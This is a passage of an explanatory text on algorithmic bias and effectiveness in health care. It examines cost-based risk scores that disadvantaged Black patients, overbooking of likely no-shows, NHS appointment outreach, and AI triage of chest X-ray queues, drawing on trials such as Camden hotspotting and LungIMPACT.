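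| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The new group accounted for 41% more of the sample's chronic illness and about a quarter less of its total spending. Its share of avoidable costs hardly changed, falling from 18.7% to 18.2%.

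The avoidable costs matter most to the program's finances. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management reduces spending mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore not a particularly good proxy for savings, as well as being a poor one for health. A manager who cared only about saving money would have had reason to prefer the avoidable-cost label, which would also have raised the Black share to 21%.

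A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, as they did in the diabetes model's training data, the count understates their needs too, and the true gap at equal scores may be larger than 26.3%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a statistic based on how readily a model learns from each group's data to compare cost and chronic-condition labels. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients appeared with cost labels but not with the chronic-conditions label. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained.

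### Could doctors correct the score?

Doctors could correct the score, since the hospital sent them the names of everyone above the 55th percentile. Of the sample, 1.3% enrolled, and 19.2% of these patients were Black. To measure the doctors' effect, the researchers simulated a program that enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score level but picked them at random. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, a difference well within what chance would produce.

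The records held enough information to select patients better. When a simulation selected the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the cost score, Black patients made up 26.9% of those enrolled. When it ignored the cost score and selected the patients with the worst predicted health, they made up 29.2%, and the simulated program covered more than twice as much of the sample's chronic illness as the real program did.

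Enrollment depended on doctors' decisions and also on the hospital's administrative rules about which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. The simulations couldn't reproduce all of these rules. The result still suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on clinicians to correct for a wrong label. A doctor who receives a ranked list sees the patients one at a time, so it is hard to notice that the list leaves out too many sick people from one group.

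### The manufacturer's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The researchers and the company then tried to fix the algorithm. They kept the existing sample, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Some improvement was almost certain, because the new label included health and the test also measured health. The size of the improvement is more informative, since the company achieved it without new kinds of data or a new statistical method. The test used stored records, so it couldn't show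 whether anybody became healthier. The researchers described releasing an improved version as a goal for a later round of development, and they worked on it without pay. They also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health care algorithms, according to NIHCM, the health care foundation that funded the study.

The paper didn't name the company or its product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum. Optum is a division of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer. On the day the paper appeared in print, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate by race or to stop using it.

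UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, which doctors could address. In another statement, which Morse quotes in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum called the researchers' conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading." It described the cost model as "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients, and said the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

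The company was right that its model predicted costs accurately, and nobody disputed this. The dispute was about using predicted cost to decide who needed care. On that point, the company relied on doctors' judgment in its reply, but that judgment had changed the program's racial makeup very little at the hospital in the study. The reply shows how a wrong label can stay in use when a vendor supplies an accurate cost forecast and a hospital treats it as a forecast of need, because each can say that its own part of the work was sound.

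Optum was not unusual. The Society of Actuaries, the professional body for insurance statisticians, measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms, including Optum's, by how well they predicted cost. A vendor that switched to a health label would probably have done worse in that comparison, as the chronic-conditions model in the table did on total cost. Scientific American asked eight leading health insurers and the Society of Actuaries to comment on the study, and all declined. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, used the study's definition of racial bias to test its own risk scores.

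### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

This general problem is called label choice bias, which Obermeyer and colleagues define as the difference between the best prediction of what one wants to know and the prediction of a model trained on a recorded label. If a group's spending per unit of illness is $k$, a model that predicts cost perfectly and admits patients at a cut-off of $T$ will require $T/k$ units of illness from that group. Two groups face the same standard only if $k$ is the same for both, and developers can't check this from cost data alone.

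In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue more generally that an algorithm trained to predict a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Developers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with its label, so a model with the wrong label can pass that test for every group, as the cost score nearly did.

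In a presentation, Mullainathan (2021) reasoned that because the algorithm predicted the use of health care equally well for Black and White patients, the fault had to lie in the choice of what to predict. The algorithm had optimized the objective it was given, but that objective was incomplete. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask, before they build a model, whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering that question requires a second measure of health, which many organizations with a billing database don't have.

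The same problem arises outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and that hiring algorithms predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices. In each case, a model could become more accurate at predicting its target without its decisions becoming fairer.

### Does the extra care help?

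A hospital could change its label from cost to health need and still gain little if the program itself doesn't work. The 2019 study shows that using the score left sick Black patients out of the program, but not how much healthier the program would have made them, because extra nursing doesn't necessarily help patients who have high costs or serious illnesses.

The best-known test of such a program took place in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, a local organization, used daily hospital data to find "superutilizers," people who use health care very heavily. Its program had attracted national attention and federal money. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial of the program with 800 hospital patients. All of them had at least one earlier hospital stay in the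 previous six months, at least two chronic conditions, and other difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or a long list of medicines. People who met the criteria made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

After patients in the treatment group left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. These patients had an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls. The control group received the usual care.

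Within 180 days, 62.3% of the treatment group and 61.7% of the control group had returned to hospital. After adjustment, the treatment group's rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The program also made no detectable difference to the number of readmissions, days in hospital, hospital charges or deaths. It slightly raised the share of patients who received food assistance.

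In the treatment group, the chance of a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrollment to the six months after. It fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that comparison, the program would have looked very successful. The Coalition had found these patients at a particularly bad time in their lives, and many would have needed less hospital care afterwards anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

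The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, a fall of about 9.6 points, so it may have missed a smaller one that still mattered to patients. The staff also struggled to deliver the program as planned. Only 28% of patients had both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, partly because some had no stable housing or telephone and clinics had few open appointments. The trial also didn't test Impact Pro or any other cost score, because the Coalition chose patients by their hospital admissions and the complexity of their lives.

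It is still relevant to cost scores, which identify much the same people. A model that predicts next year's costs can correct for some regression to the mean, because it learns from past patients whose costs fell, but it can't identify which of the remaining costs a nurse could prevent. Finkelstein and colleagues note that even among patients whose costs stay high, potentially preventable hospital stays account for little of the spending.

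Three years later, researchers from the Coalition and the health care organization Kaiser Permanente looked for patients whom the program might have helped (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*). They used data from before random assignment to predict who would take an active part, then compared the treatment and control groups among the 20% most likely to do so (156 people). Within 30 days, 19.0% of treated patients and 31.2% of controls returned to hospital. At 180 days the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

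This is weaker evidence than the original result because the subgroup is small, the analysis tried several outcomes and cut-offs, and some of the researchers worked for the organization that ran the program. The patients most likely to take part averaged 2.0 recent hospital admissions, compared with 2.7 in the full sample, and more of them had stable housing. If they did benefit most, a program that ranked patients by hospital use would have put many of them near the bottom of its list.

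Other programs have done better. *Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions* (Carter, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) reported a trial of 550 adults in which patients with a community health worker were significantly less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. In a later breakdown of the results, the effect held for patients who went to short-term rehabilitation but not for those who went straight home. Support after discharge had also reduced readmissions in earlier trials, mostly with older patients whose lives were less complicated than those of the Camden patients. Extra care can work, but its effect depends on the patient and the program, so even an accurate measure of illness can't replace an estimate of how much a patient will benefit.

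### Are cost-based scores still in use?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the health systems that still rank patients by predicted cost, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is indirect. The figure of 200 million people often cited with this case is an industry estimate, from 2019 or earlier, of how many Americans are scored each year by tools of this general type from many vendors. It doesn't show how many health systems still rank patients by cost.

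Cost and service use remain common proxies for health. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers often measure health by medical spending or by how often people use services, because health itself is difficult to measure. Bacaj (2026), in *Finding the Right Five Percent*, writes that many methods for choosing patients still emphasize past use of care. The claim is weak evidence of how common these methods are, because Bacaj is an executive at a company that sells services in this market and has an interest in describing older methods as imprecise.

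Some programs use labels other than cost. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) uses federal quality indicators for avoidable hospital admissions to define the outcome of one of the prediction models for Maryland's primary care program. This outcome is closer than total spending to what extra primary care might prevent. But it still records care received, so a patient who needed a hospital bed and stayed at home counts the same as one who was well.

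## Who waits when a scheduler overbooks likely no-shows?

The cost score failed because its label was wrong. Appointment scheduling doesn't have that problem, because clinics want to predict attendance and can easily record it. But it can still treat patients unfairly when an optimizer uses the predictions to decide who gets which slot.

### How predictive overbooking works

A no-show is a patient who misses an appointment without telling the clinic in time. That patient goes without care, and the doctor may sit idle while someone else who wanted the slot also goes without. Overbooking means giving the same slot to more than one patient. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that overbooking lets other people use the lost time but does nothing for the patient who didn't come.

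The crudest method adds extra patients to every session at a flat rate. Predictive overbooking works in two stages. A machine learning model first estimates each patient's probability of attending from information such as earlier no-shows, the day of the week, zip code and employment status. An optimizer then uses these probabilities to search for the schedule with the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is usually a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime, as it was in the program at Irene's clinic. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that minimize these three quantities as representative of the field.

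Overbooking likely no-shows can benefit patients as a whole. In *Patient no-show predictive model development using multiple data sources*, predictive overbooking reduced waiting by at least 6%, overtime by 27% and total cost by 3% compared with common flat-rate methods. But even when total waiting falls, some patients can still do most of it.

### Which patients share a slot

Suppose a doctor has three 30-minute slots and four patients. Two patients each attend with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6, all independently. The clinic can expect three people to come, so it double-books the last slot. If both patients in that slot turn up, one of them waits 30 minutes and the doctor finishes 30 minutes late.

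Two patients who each attend with probability 0.6 will both come 36% of the time, so the expected wait is $0.6\times0.6\times30=10.8$ minutes. For two patients who each attend with probability 0.9, it is $0.9\times0.9\times30=24.3$ minutes. In this example, expected overtime and expected idle time across the session each equal the expected wait, so an objective that adds all three with equal weights is three times the expected wait.

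| Patients in the double-booked slot | Expected waiting (minutes) | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.6 | 10.8 | 32.4 |
| One 0.6, one 0.9 | 16.2 | 48.6 |
| Both 0.9 | 24.3 | 72.9 |

The optimizer pairs the two less reliable patients, so the more reliable patients never wait. One of the paired patients waits only if both come, so whoever waits has kept the appointment. If the clinic tosses a coin to decide who goes first, a less reliable patient who turns up waits 9 minutes on average.

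Double-booking a slot also delays patients later in the session. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five patients and four slots between 9 and 11 a.m. The most efficient schedule puts the three patients least likely to attend either in the double-booked slot or in the one right after it. Of the two reliable patients, one never waits, and the other waits only if all three less reliable patients come.

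### What a missed appointment leaves out

A no-show record counts missed visits but usually doesn't include the reasons. Irene has put off check-ups because she had no way to get to them. If she had booked those visits and missed them, a model might give her the same no-show probability as someone who forgot.

Her difficulty is common. According to the University of Reading's *Shortlisted for Research Project of the Year* (2025), patients from the most deprived neighborhoods are twice as likely to miss appointments as those from affluent areas, and the barriers include transport, inflexible work and caring for relatives. *What are we missing?* (2026), which draws on 253 documents and interviews with 61 people, reports that patients who repeatedly miss care are more likely to have several long-term conditions and have worse health outcomes. A clinic that gives likely no-shows the worst slots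 will therefore tend to give those slots to people with greater need.

The worse slot may also make the next visit harder to attend. Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* imagines an hourly worker who skips a check-up because she can't afford the time off. The clinic double-books her next appointment and the doctor sees her an hour late, so she loses three hours' pay instead of two. Samorani suggests in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that such experiences could make patients less engaged and cause further no-shows. The model's predictions would then contribute to later no-shows. This is plausible, but the research measured waiting time rather than later attendance.

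### A 30% longer wait

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this problem at a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study* in Healthcare IT News. Under state-of-the-art predictive overbooking, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

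The optimizer can produce this gap without a rule about race. If one group includes more of the patients with a probability of 0.6, that group will get more of the double-booked slots. The figure comes from experiments with one clinic's data, so it isn't an estimate for American clinics in general. It is also a ratio, so if other patients waited 10 minutes on average, Black patients would wait 13. The extra wait is a small harm on any one visit, but it falls on the same group repeatedly.

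Removing race from the prediction model doesn't close the gap, because zip code, marital status and employment status correlate with race. When the researchers removed such socioeconomic data too, Black patients still waited 10% longer. The model still included past no-shows, which also correlate with race. A clinic could remove those as well, but they are among its most useful predictors of who will come.

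### Changing the objective

The researchers' preferred solution keeps the predictions and changes what the optimizer does with them. The usual objective counts everyone's waiting time together. The race-aware objective counts only the wait of whichever racial group the schedule would keep waiting longest. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the expected waits of two groups, the optimizer minimizes

$$w_1\max(W_A,W_B)+w_2\times\text{idle time}+w_3\times\text{overtime}$$

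A schedule now scores better on waiting only if the worse-off group waits less. Samorani and colleagues also tested a race-unaware version, which minimizes the wait of the individual patients expected to wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues compare the results, measuring efficiency by how much worse each schedule scored on the original weighted sum.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
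|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| Same attendance probability for everyone | none | 14% |
| Prediction without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not significant | 1% |

A loss of 1% is surprisingly small, given that splitting the double-booked slot between a reliable and an unreliable patient raises the cost by half in the four-patient example. A large clinic has unreliable attenders of every race, so the optimizer can often swap one for another with nearly the same probability of attending. If this explains the small loss, the race-aware objective would cause a larger loss at a clinic where the groups' attendance overlapped less.

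Shanklin and colleagues conclude more generally that designers should treat prediction and optimization as separate places to intervene. They recommend keeping accurate predictions and correcting the disparity in the optimizer, but working on the model or its training data if the predictions are poor. They think designers neglect the optimizer because it is often trivial, as when a hiring program picks the candidates with the highest scores.

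This is good advice for a no-show model, but it assumes the model predicts the right thing. Optum's cost forecasts were also accurate, but the label needed to change.

### Should a scheduler use race?

A clinic that wanted to use the race-aware objective would first have to check whether it was legal. In 2022, Shanklin and colleagues wrote that US regulators had restricted the explicit use of race in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care. The Food and Drug Administration had suggested in guidance that race data be kept out of critical tasks like diagnosis, but they thought scheduling might not count as critical. Leaving race out also carries a legal risk, because data such as zip code can stand in for it. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination, and it can be unintentional. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own legal review.

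Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race helps preserve existing disparities, in reply to some people's objection that a scheduler that considers race brings racism back into a process that was supposed to be neutral. The clinic's data support them on this point, since the standard objective doesn't use race and still produced the 30% gap.

Others worry that patients who reliably attend will wait longer because of those who don't. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, called the method "a rare win-win-win situation" in *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Her description is too generous, because some patients would wait longer than they do now. Santa Clara Magazine acknowledges that white patients would have to share the wait. Harris argues more convincingly that the current systems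 penalize Black patients for socioeconomic problems outside their control. A worse slot next time seems fair if a patient could easily have come or canceled, but not if the patient had no transport, and the clinic's records rarely show which was the case.

The same reply is also a problem for the race-aware objective. A white and a Black hourly worker who both lack a car face the same barrier, but the objective protects only the racial group with the longer average wait. It might even move the white worker into the double-booked slot. The race-unaware objective would protect both workers. Samorani and colleagues say that their race-unaware methods don't achieve both efficiency and fairness, but they judge fairness by the gap between racial groups. A clinic that cared most about the patients who wait longest might reasonably accept the 4% loss.

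Harris told the VCU blog *Overbooked and Overlooked* that clinics could apply the method to other groups, such as men and women, if they found a gap between them. Clinics would have to look for each gap first, and every group they added would constrain the optimizer further.

### Calling the patient instead

Staff can also use a no-show prediction to decide whom to help. If Irene has a 60% chance of attending, a scheduler may double-book her slot. A clerk who sees the same figure could instead phone her and, if she has no transport, arrange some or offer another day.

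Several hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) now use a model to predict which patients are likely to miss appointments, and staff phone them beforehand. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, studied a 2024 pilot at an NHS trust, the organization that runs a group of hospitals. The trust bought a model from an American supplier, which had already removed sex and ethnicity from it. Clerical staff used the model's scores to choose whom to phone and could offer help such as transport or an interpreter.

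In the first phase, staff in nine outpatient services called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. Non-attendance fell significantly in three services, but all three were also trying other ways to reduce it. In the second phase, non-attendance fell significantly in one of four services, from 20.4% to 19.1%. The same service's rate had risen to 22.2% in the first phase, but the statistical test could not detect this as harm because it was designed to detect only falls.

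One service had a non-attendance rate of 7.2% when staff called 39% of patients and 10.3% when they called 8%. This suggests the calls helped, but non-attendance also fell significantly at another service after staff called only 3%. Observers found that many clerks struggled with the software, were unsure whom to call, or didn't see the calls as part of their job. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get the calls made than of their effect on attendance.

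More recent figures from Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust look much better. In *How are Shelford Trusts working to reduce missed appointments*, Ellie Carter reports that missed appointments among high-risk patients at the trust's surgical hub fell from 44% to 14% after August 2025, and that 2.5 more patients a week had surgery as a result. The number of patients who have surgery is a closer measure of benefit than the attendance rate. However, Carter works for the association of hospitals that includes this trust, and the report has no comparison group. Carter also reports that teams called 14% of high-risk patients in 2025. If that share applied at the hub, calls could explain at most 14 points of the 30-point fall.

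Since 2023, Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust has used a model that also shows staff the likely reasons for a patient's risk, such as long travel times. Staff can then offer travel costs, an interpreter or a more flexible time. The University of Reading, which helped develop the model, reports a 40% reduction in missed appointments among high-risk patients and savings of up to £250,000 in 2023/24. At the university's figure of £130 per appointment, £250,000 is equivalent to about 1,900 appointments out of 694,199, or less than 0.3%. But the care may have been worth much more than £130 to each patient who got to see a doctor.

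London South Bank University's *A pragmatic trial of an Artificial intelligence DRiven appOInTment maNagEment SyStem (ADROITNESS)* (2024), an evaluation for NHS England, examined software from the company DrDoctor at two trusts. The software predicted no-shows accurately, but missed appointments didn't fall detectably in the three specialties studied. Extra text messages didn't help, and staff spoke to too few patients by phone to show whether conversations would. Later that year, PharmiWeb (2024) published DrDoctor's announcement that AI could reduce missed appointments by 30%.

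*What are we missing?* criticizes such programs for treating each missed appointment as a separate event and aiming mainly to reduce the total for the service's benefit. A patient who has avoided doctors for years may need a kind of care that a reminder call can't provide. The criticism applies less to Royal Berkshire's offers of practical help than to automatic text messages, although both are judged largely by the number of missed appointments.

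Some software combines outreach with overbooking. NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) announced that ten more trusts would use a system from Deep Medical after missed appointments fell by almost a third in a six-month pilot. The system offers people more convenient times, including evenings and weekends, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS will expand use of waiting list-busting AI after pilot*. It also makes back-up bookings in case they don't come.

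Overbooking likely no-shows can work against helping them attend. Suppose the clinic with three slots double-books its two less reliable patients, then phones them and arranges transport, which raises each one's probability of attending from 0.6 to 0.9. The expected number of patients seen rises from 3 to 3.6, but the expected wait rises from 10.8 minutes to 24.3, and the weighted sum the clinic is trying to minimize rises from 32.4 to 54.9. After helping these patients attend, the clinic does worse on its own objective because the sum doesn't include the benefit of a completed visit and counts a patient who stays at home as waiting zero minutes. To avoid the extra waiting, the clinic would need a fourth slot, the expense that managers overbook to avoid.

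## Does a faster X-ray reading queue bring a faster diagnosis?

AI can change the order in which radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, read patients' X-rays. This is meant to get the sickest patients their results sooner, so that they are also diagnosed and treated sooner. Hospitals can easily time the results, but following patients through to diagnosis takes much longer. A large randomized trial did so in 2026 and found that faster results made no detectable difference to how soon patients were diagnosed.

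### How AI reorders the queue

Many radiologists read images in the order they arrive, unless another doctor asks for an immediate reading. AI triage software checks each new image for signs of a dangerous condition and moves the images it flags ahead of the rest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first such product in 2018, for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery. In terms of the $c\mu$ rule, the software predicts which patients have a high $c$.

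Some products only notify the radiologist and don't reorder the reading queue. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which programs that reordered the queue cut reporting times by 43.7%, while those that only sent notifications cut them by 7.6%.

Reordering the queue doesn't add reading time, so moving some patients up makes others wait longer. FDA researchers modeled both effects mathematically in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per image and is busy 80% of the time. One image in ten shows the disease. The AI flags 95% of those images and, by mistake, 12% of the others. If the radiologist reads images in arrival order, the average wait is 40 minutes. With the AI, the model's equations give an average wait of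 about 2 minutes for a flagged image and 50 minutes for an unflagged one. Since the AI flags about a fifth of all images, the overall average is still 40 minutes.

For patients who have the disease, the average wait is now

$$0.95\times1.9+0.05\times49.7\approx4.3\text{ minutes}$$

which is about 36 minutes less than before. But the one sick patient in 20 whom the AI misses waits 10 minutes longer than before.

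Thompson and colleagues propose measuring how well a product works by the average time it saves diseased patients. That measure leaves out patients with a different dangerous disease that the software isn't designed to detect. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulated a queue with several diseases and several AI products, and found that analyzing only the targeted patients could miss delays for others, such as people with bleeding around the brain.

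Thompson and colleagues also estimate that saving 40 minutes in the queue would help about 11% of patients. They cite stroke research in which 3.9% of patients ended up less disabled for every 15 minutes earlier that treatment began. The estimate assumes that every minute saved in the queue brings treatment forward by a minute.

### Why hospitals measure turnaround time

The usual measure of success is report turnaround time. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* defines this as the time from an examination until the referring clinician can see a verified report. Like emergency department times, it is easy to collect, and the radiology department controls most of what happens in that time. It also matters to patients, since doctors often can't act on an image until somebody has read it.

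In August 2023, NHS England set national limits on reporting times, with a maximum of four weeks for any image and less for urgent ones. It expected the limits to help hospitals meet their cancer diagnosis targets, citing a "clear link" between reporting delays and how soon patients are diagnosed and treated. The national data recorded turnaround in whole days but not how urgent each request was, so at first NHS England could see how fast a hospital reported images but not whether it reported the urgent ones first.

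### The longest wait

An early simulation showed why average turnaround isn't a sufficient measure. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues modeled the X-ray department of a university hospital in Hamburg. They based the pace of work on 1,408 real examinations and the mix of illnesses on 600. Their AI looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays.

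The AI was tested at two settings. The first missed 18% of collapsed lungs and gave false alarms for 5% of patients without one. The second missed 5% and gave false alarms for 20%. The table gives turnaround times in minutes.

| Reading order | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
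| AI, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI, few false alarms, with maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

The AI cut the average time for collapsed lungs from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. The longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 at the same setting, and to 1,293 (more than 21 hours) at the other setting. (The paper's abstract pairs the 35.6-minute average with the 1,293-minute maximum, although they come from different settings.) If the AI missed a collapsed lung and saw nothing else wrong, it put the image at the end of the queue, and flagged images that arrived later kept going ahead of it.

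The setting with fewer misses had the longer maximum wait. About 3.8% of the million patients, or 38,000 people, had a collapsed lung. Missing 18% of them means about 6,800 misses, and missing 5% still means 1,900, so both settings left many patients who could face a very long wait. The setting with fewer misses also raised more false alarms, which put more patients ahead of the ones the AI missed.

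The average wait can fall while the total harm from waiting rises. In an invented example, 100 patients with collapsed lungs each wait 80 minutes. An AI cuts the wait to 20 minutes for 95 of them, but the other five now wait 10 hours. The average falls to 49 minutes. If harm grows in proportion to the wait, total harm also falls. But if harm grows with the square of the wait, so that doubling the wait quadruples the harm, total harm nearly triples.

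The longest wait is an imperfect measure too. In this simulation, it reflects one patient in 30 years of work and doesn't show how many others waited nearly as long. A hospital would learn more by counting the seriously ill patients who waited longer than, say, four hours.

### Setting a maximum wait

Baltruschat and colleagues added a safeguard that moves an X-ray to the front of the queue once it has waited longer than a set time. Because the program uses arrival times, it can do this without identifying which images the AI got wrong.

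The rule cut the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung from 1,178 minutes to 979 and raised the average by only about three minutes. The new maximum is still 89 minutes longer than the 890 in arrival order, so the researchers slightly overstate the result when they write that the rule brought the maximum down to the current standard. For the other seven findings, the maximum stayed near 1,300 minutes, compared with roughly 900 in arrival order.

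A shorter limit wouldn't necessarily work better. If it is too short, almost every image reaches it and gets top priority, so the department is again reading images in order of arrival. Any such rule also moves some patients forward only because they have waited long, as English hospitals did when they admitted long waiters ahead of urgent cases. In the simulation, moving long waiters forward delayed patients with collapsed lungs very little.

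The AI in this study is now old, and the researchers expected it to do worse on the hospital's own patients, because most of its training images came from outpatients. Better software would miss fewer cases, but even the perfect AI in the table made patients with normal X-rays wait 51 minutes longer on average. That delay is probably justified when the patient who moves ahead has a collapsed lung. The benefit is less obvious for a mass, which may be a cancer, because the AI cut the average turnaround for masses by about 17 minutes and cancer patients often wait weeks for a diagnosis.

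### The LungIMPACT trial

The LungIMPACT trial tested whether faster X-ray reports lead to faster diagnoses of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, Nature Medicine, March 2026) presents the results. The analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England.

The researchers randomly assigned days, rather than individual patients, to have AI alerts on or off. When alerts were on, the software immediately flagged suspicious X-rays so that staff could read those first; otherwise, staff read X-rays in the usual way. The AI analyzed every X-ray on both kinds of day, and its findings were available to the radiologist or specially trained radiographer writing the report. The groups therefore differed only in when staff received the AI's information, according to the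 trial's registration (ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023)). The main outcomes were the time from X-ray to CT scan, which gives a much more detailed picture of the chest, and the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis.

| Median time from X-ray | AI priority on | AI priority off |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To CT scan, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
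| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of lung cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The reporting times come from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. The median time to a CT scan is longer than the median time to a diagnosis because it covers 13,347 scans, mostly of people who did not have lung cancer, while the time to diagnosis covers only the 558 people who did. None of the differences in timing after the report was statistically significant, nor was the difference in how advanced the cancers were.

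The AI cut the median reporting time by 13 hours. Even if all of that time had carried through to the diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed only about half a day sooner, after a wait of more than six weeks. The trial couldn't have detected such a small change, because its 95% confidence interval for the change in time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way.

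The investigators had hoped for much more than half a day because they thought an early report might get a patient into the CT scanner on the same visit. England's lung cancer standard calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and ideally on the same day. In the trial, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the same day and 477 within 72 hours. According to UCLH, hospitals routinely missed the standard whether the AI's priority system was on or off.

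### Where the delay was

"The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator. After the report, somebody has to tell the patient, book the CT scan and a clinic appointment, and arrange a meeting of specialists.

Reporting an X-ray earlier may not bring a faster diagnosis if the patient then has to wait for a CT scan. Suppose a hospital can do 20 CT scans a day and has 300 people waiting, so a new patient waits 15 days. If every request arrives 13 hours earlier, the scanner still does 20 scans a day, and everyone is scanned on the same date as before. X-ray turnaround improves by 13 hours, but patients spend those 13 hours in the CT queue instead.

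Staff at the five trusts had seen this problem before the results came out, according to interviews conducted between September 2022 and January 2024 for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026). One radiologist said that fitting in one patient for a same-day scan would delay another, and compared it to squeezing a balloon. Staff at another site, which already offered same-day CT scans before the AI arrived, expected the AI to make little difference. Patients described earlier delays, when their family doctors didn't send them for an X-ray.

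An earlier trial provides the best evidence that changing the next step can speed up diagnosis. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) covered 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital and did not use AI. In some sessions, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose image looked suspicious. In the others, they reported within 24 hours and patients followed the usual route. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with the immediate service and 63 days without it.

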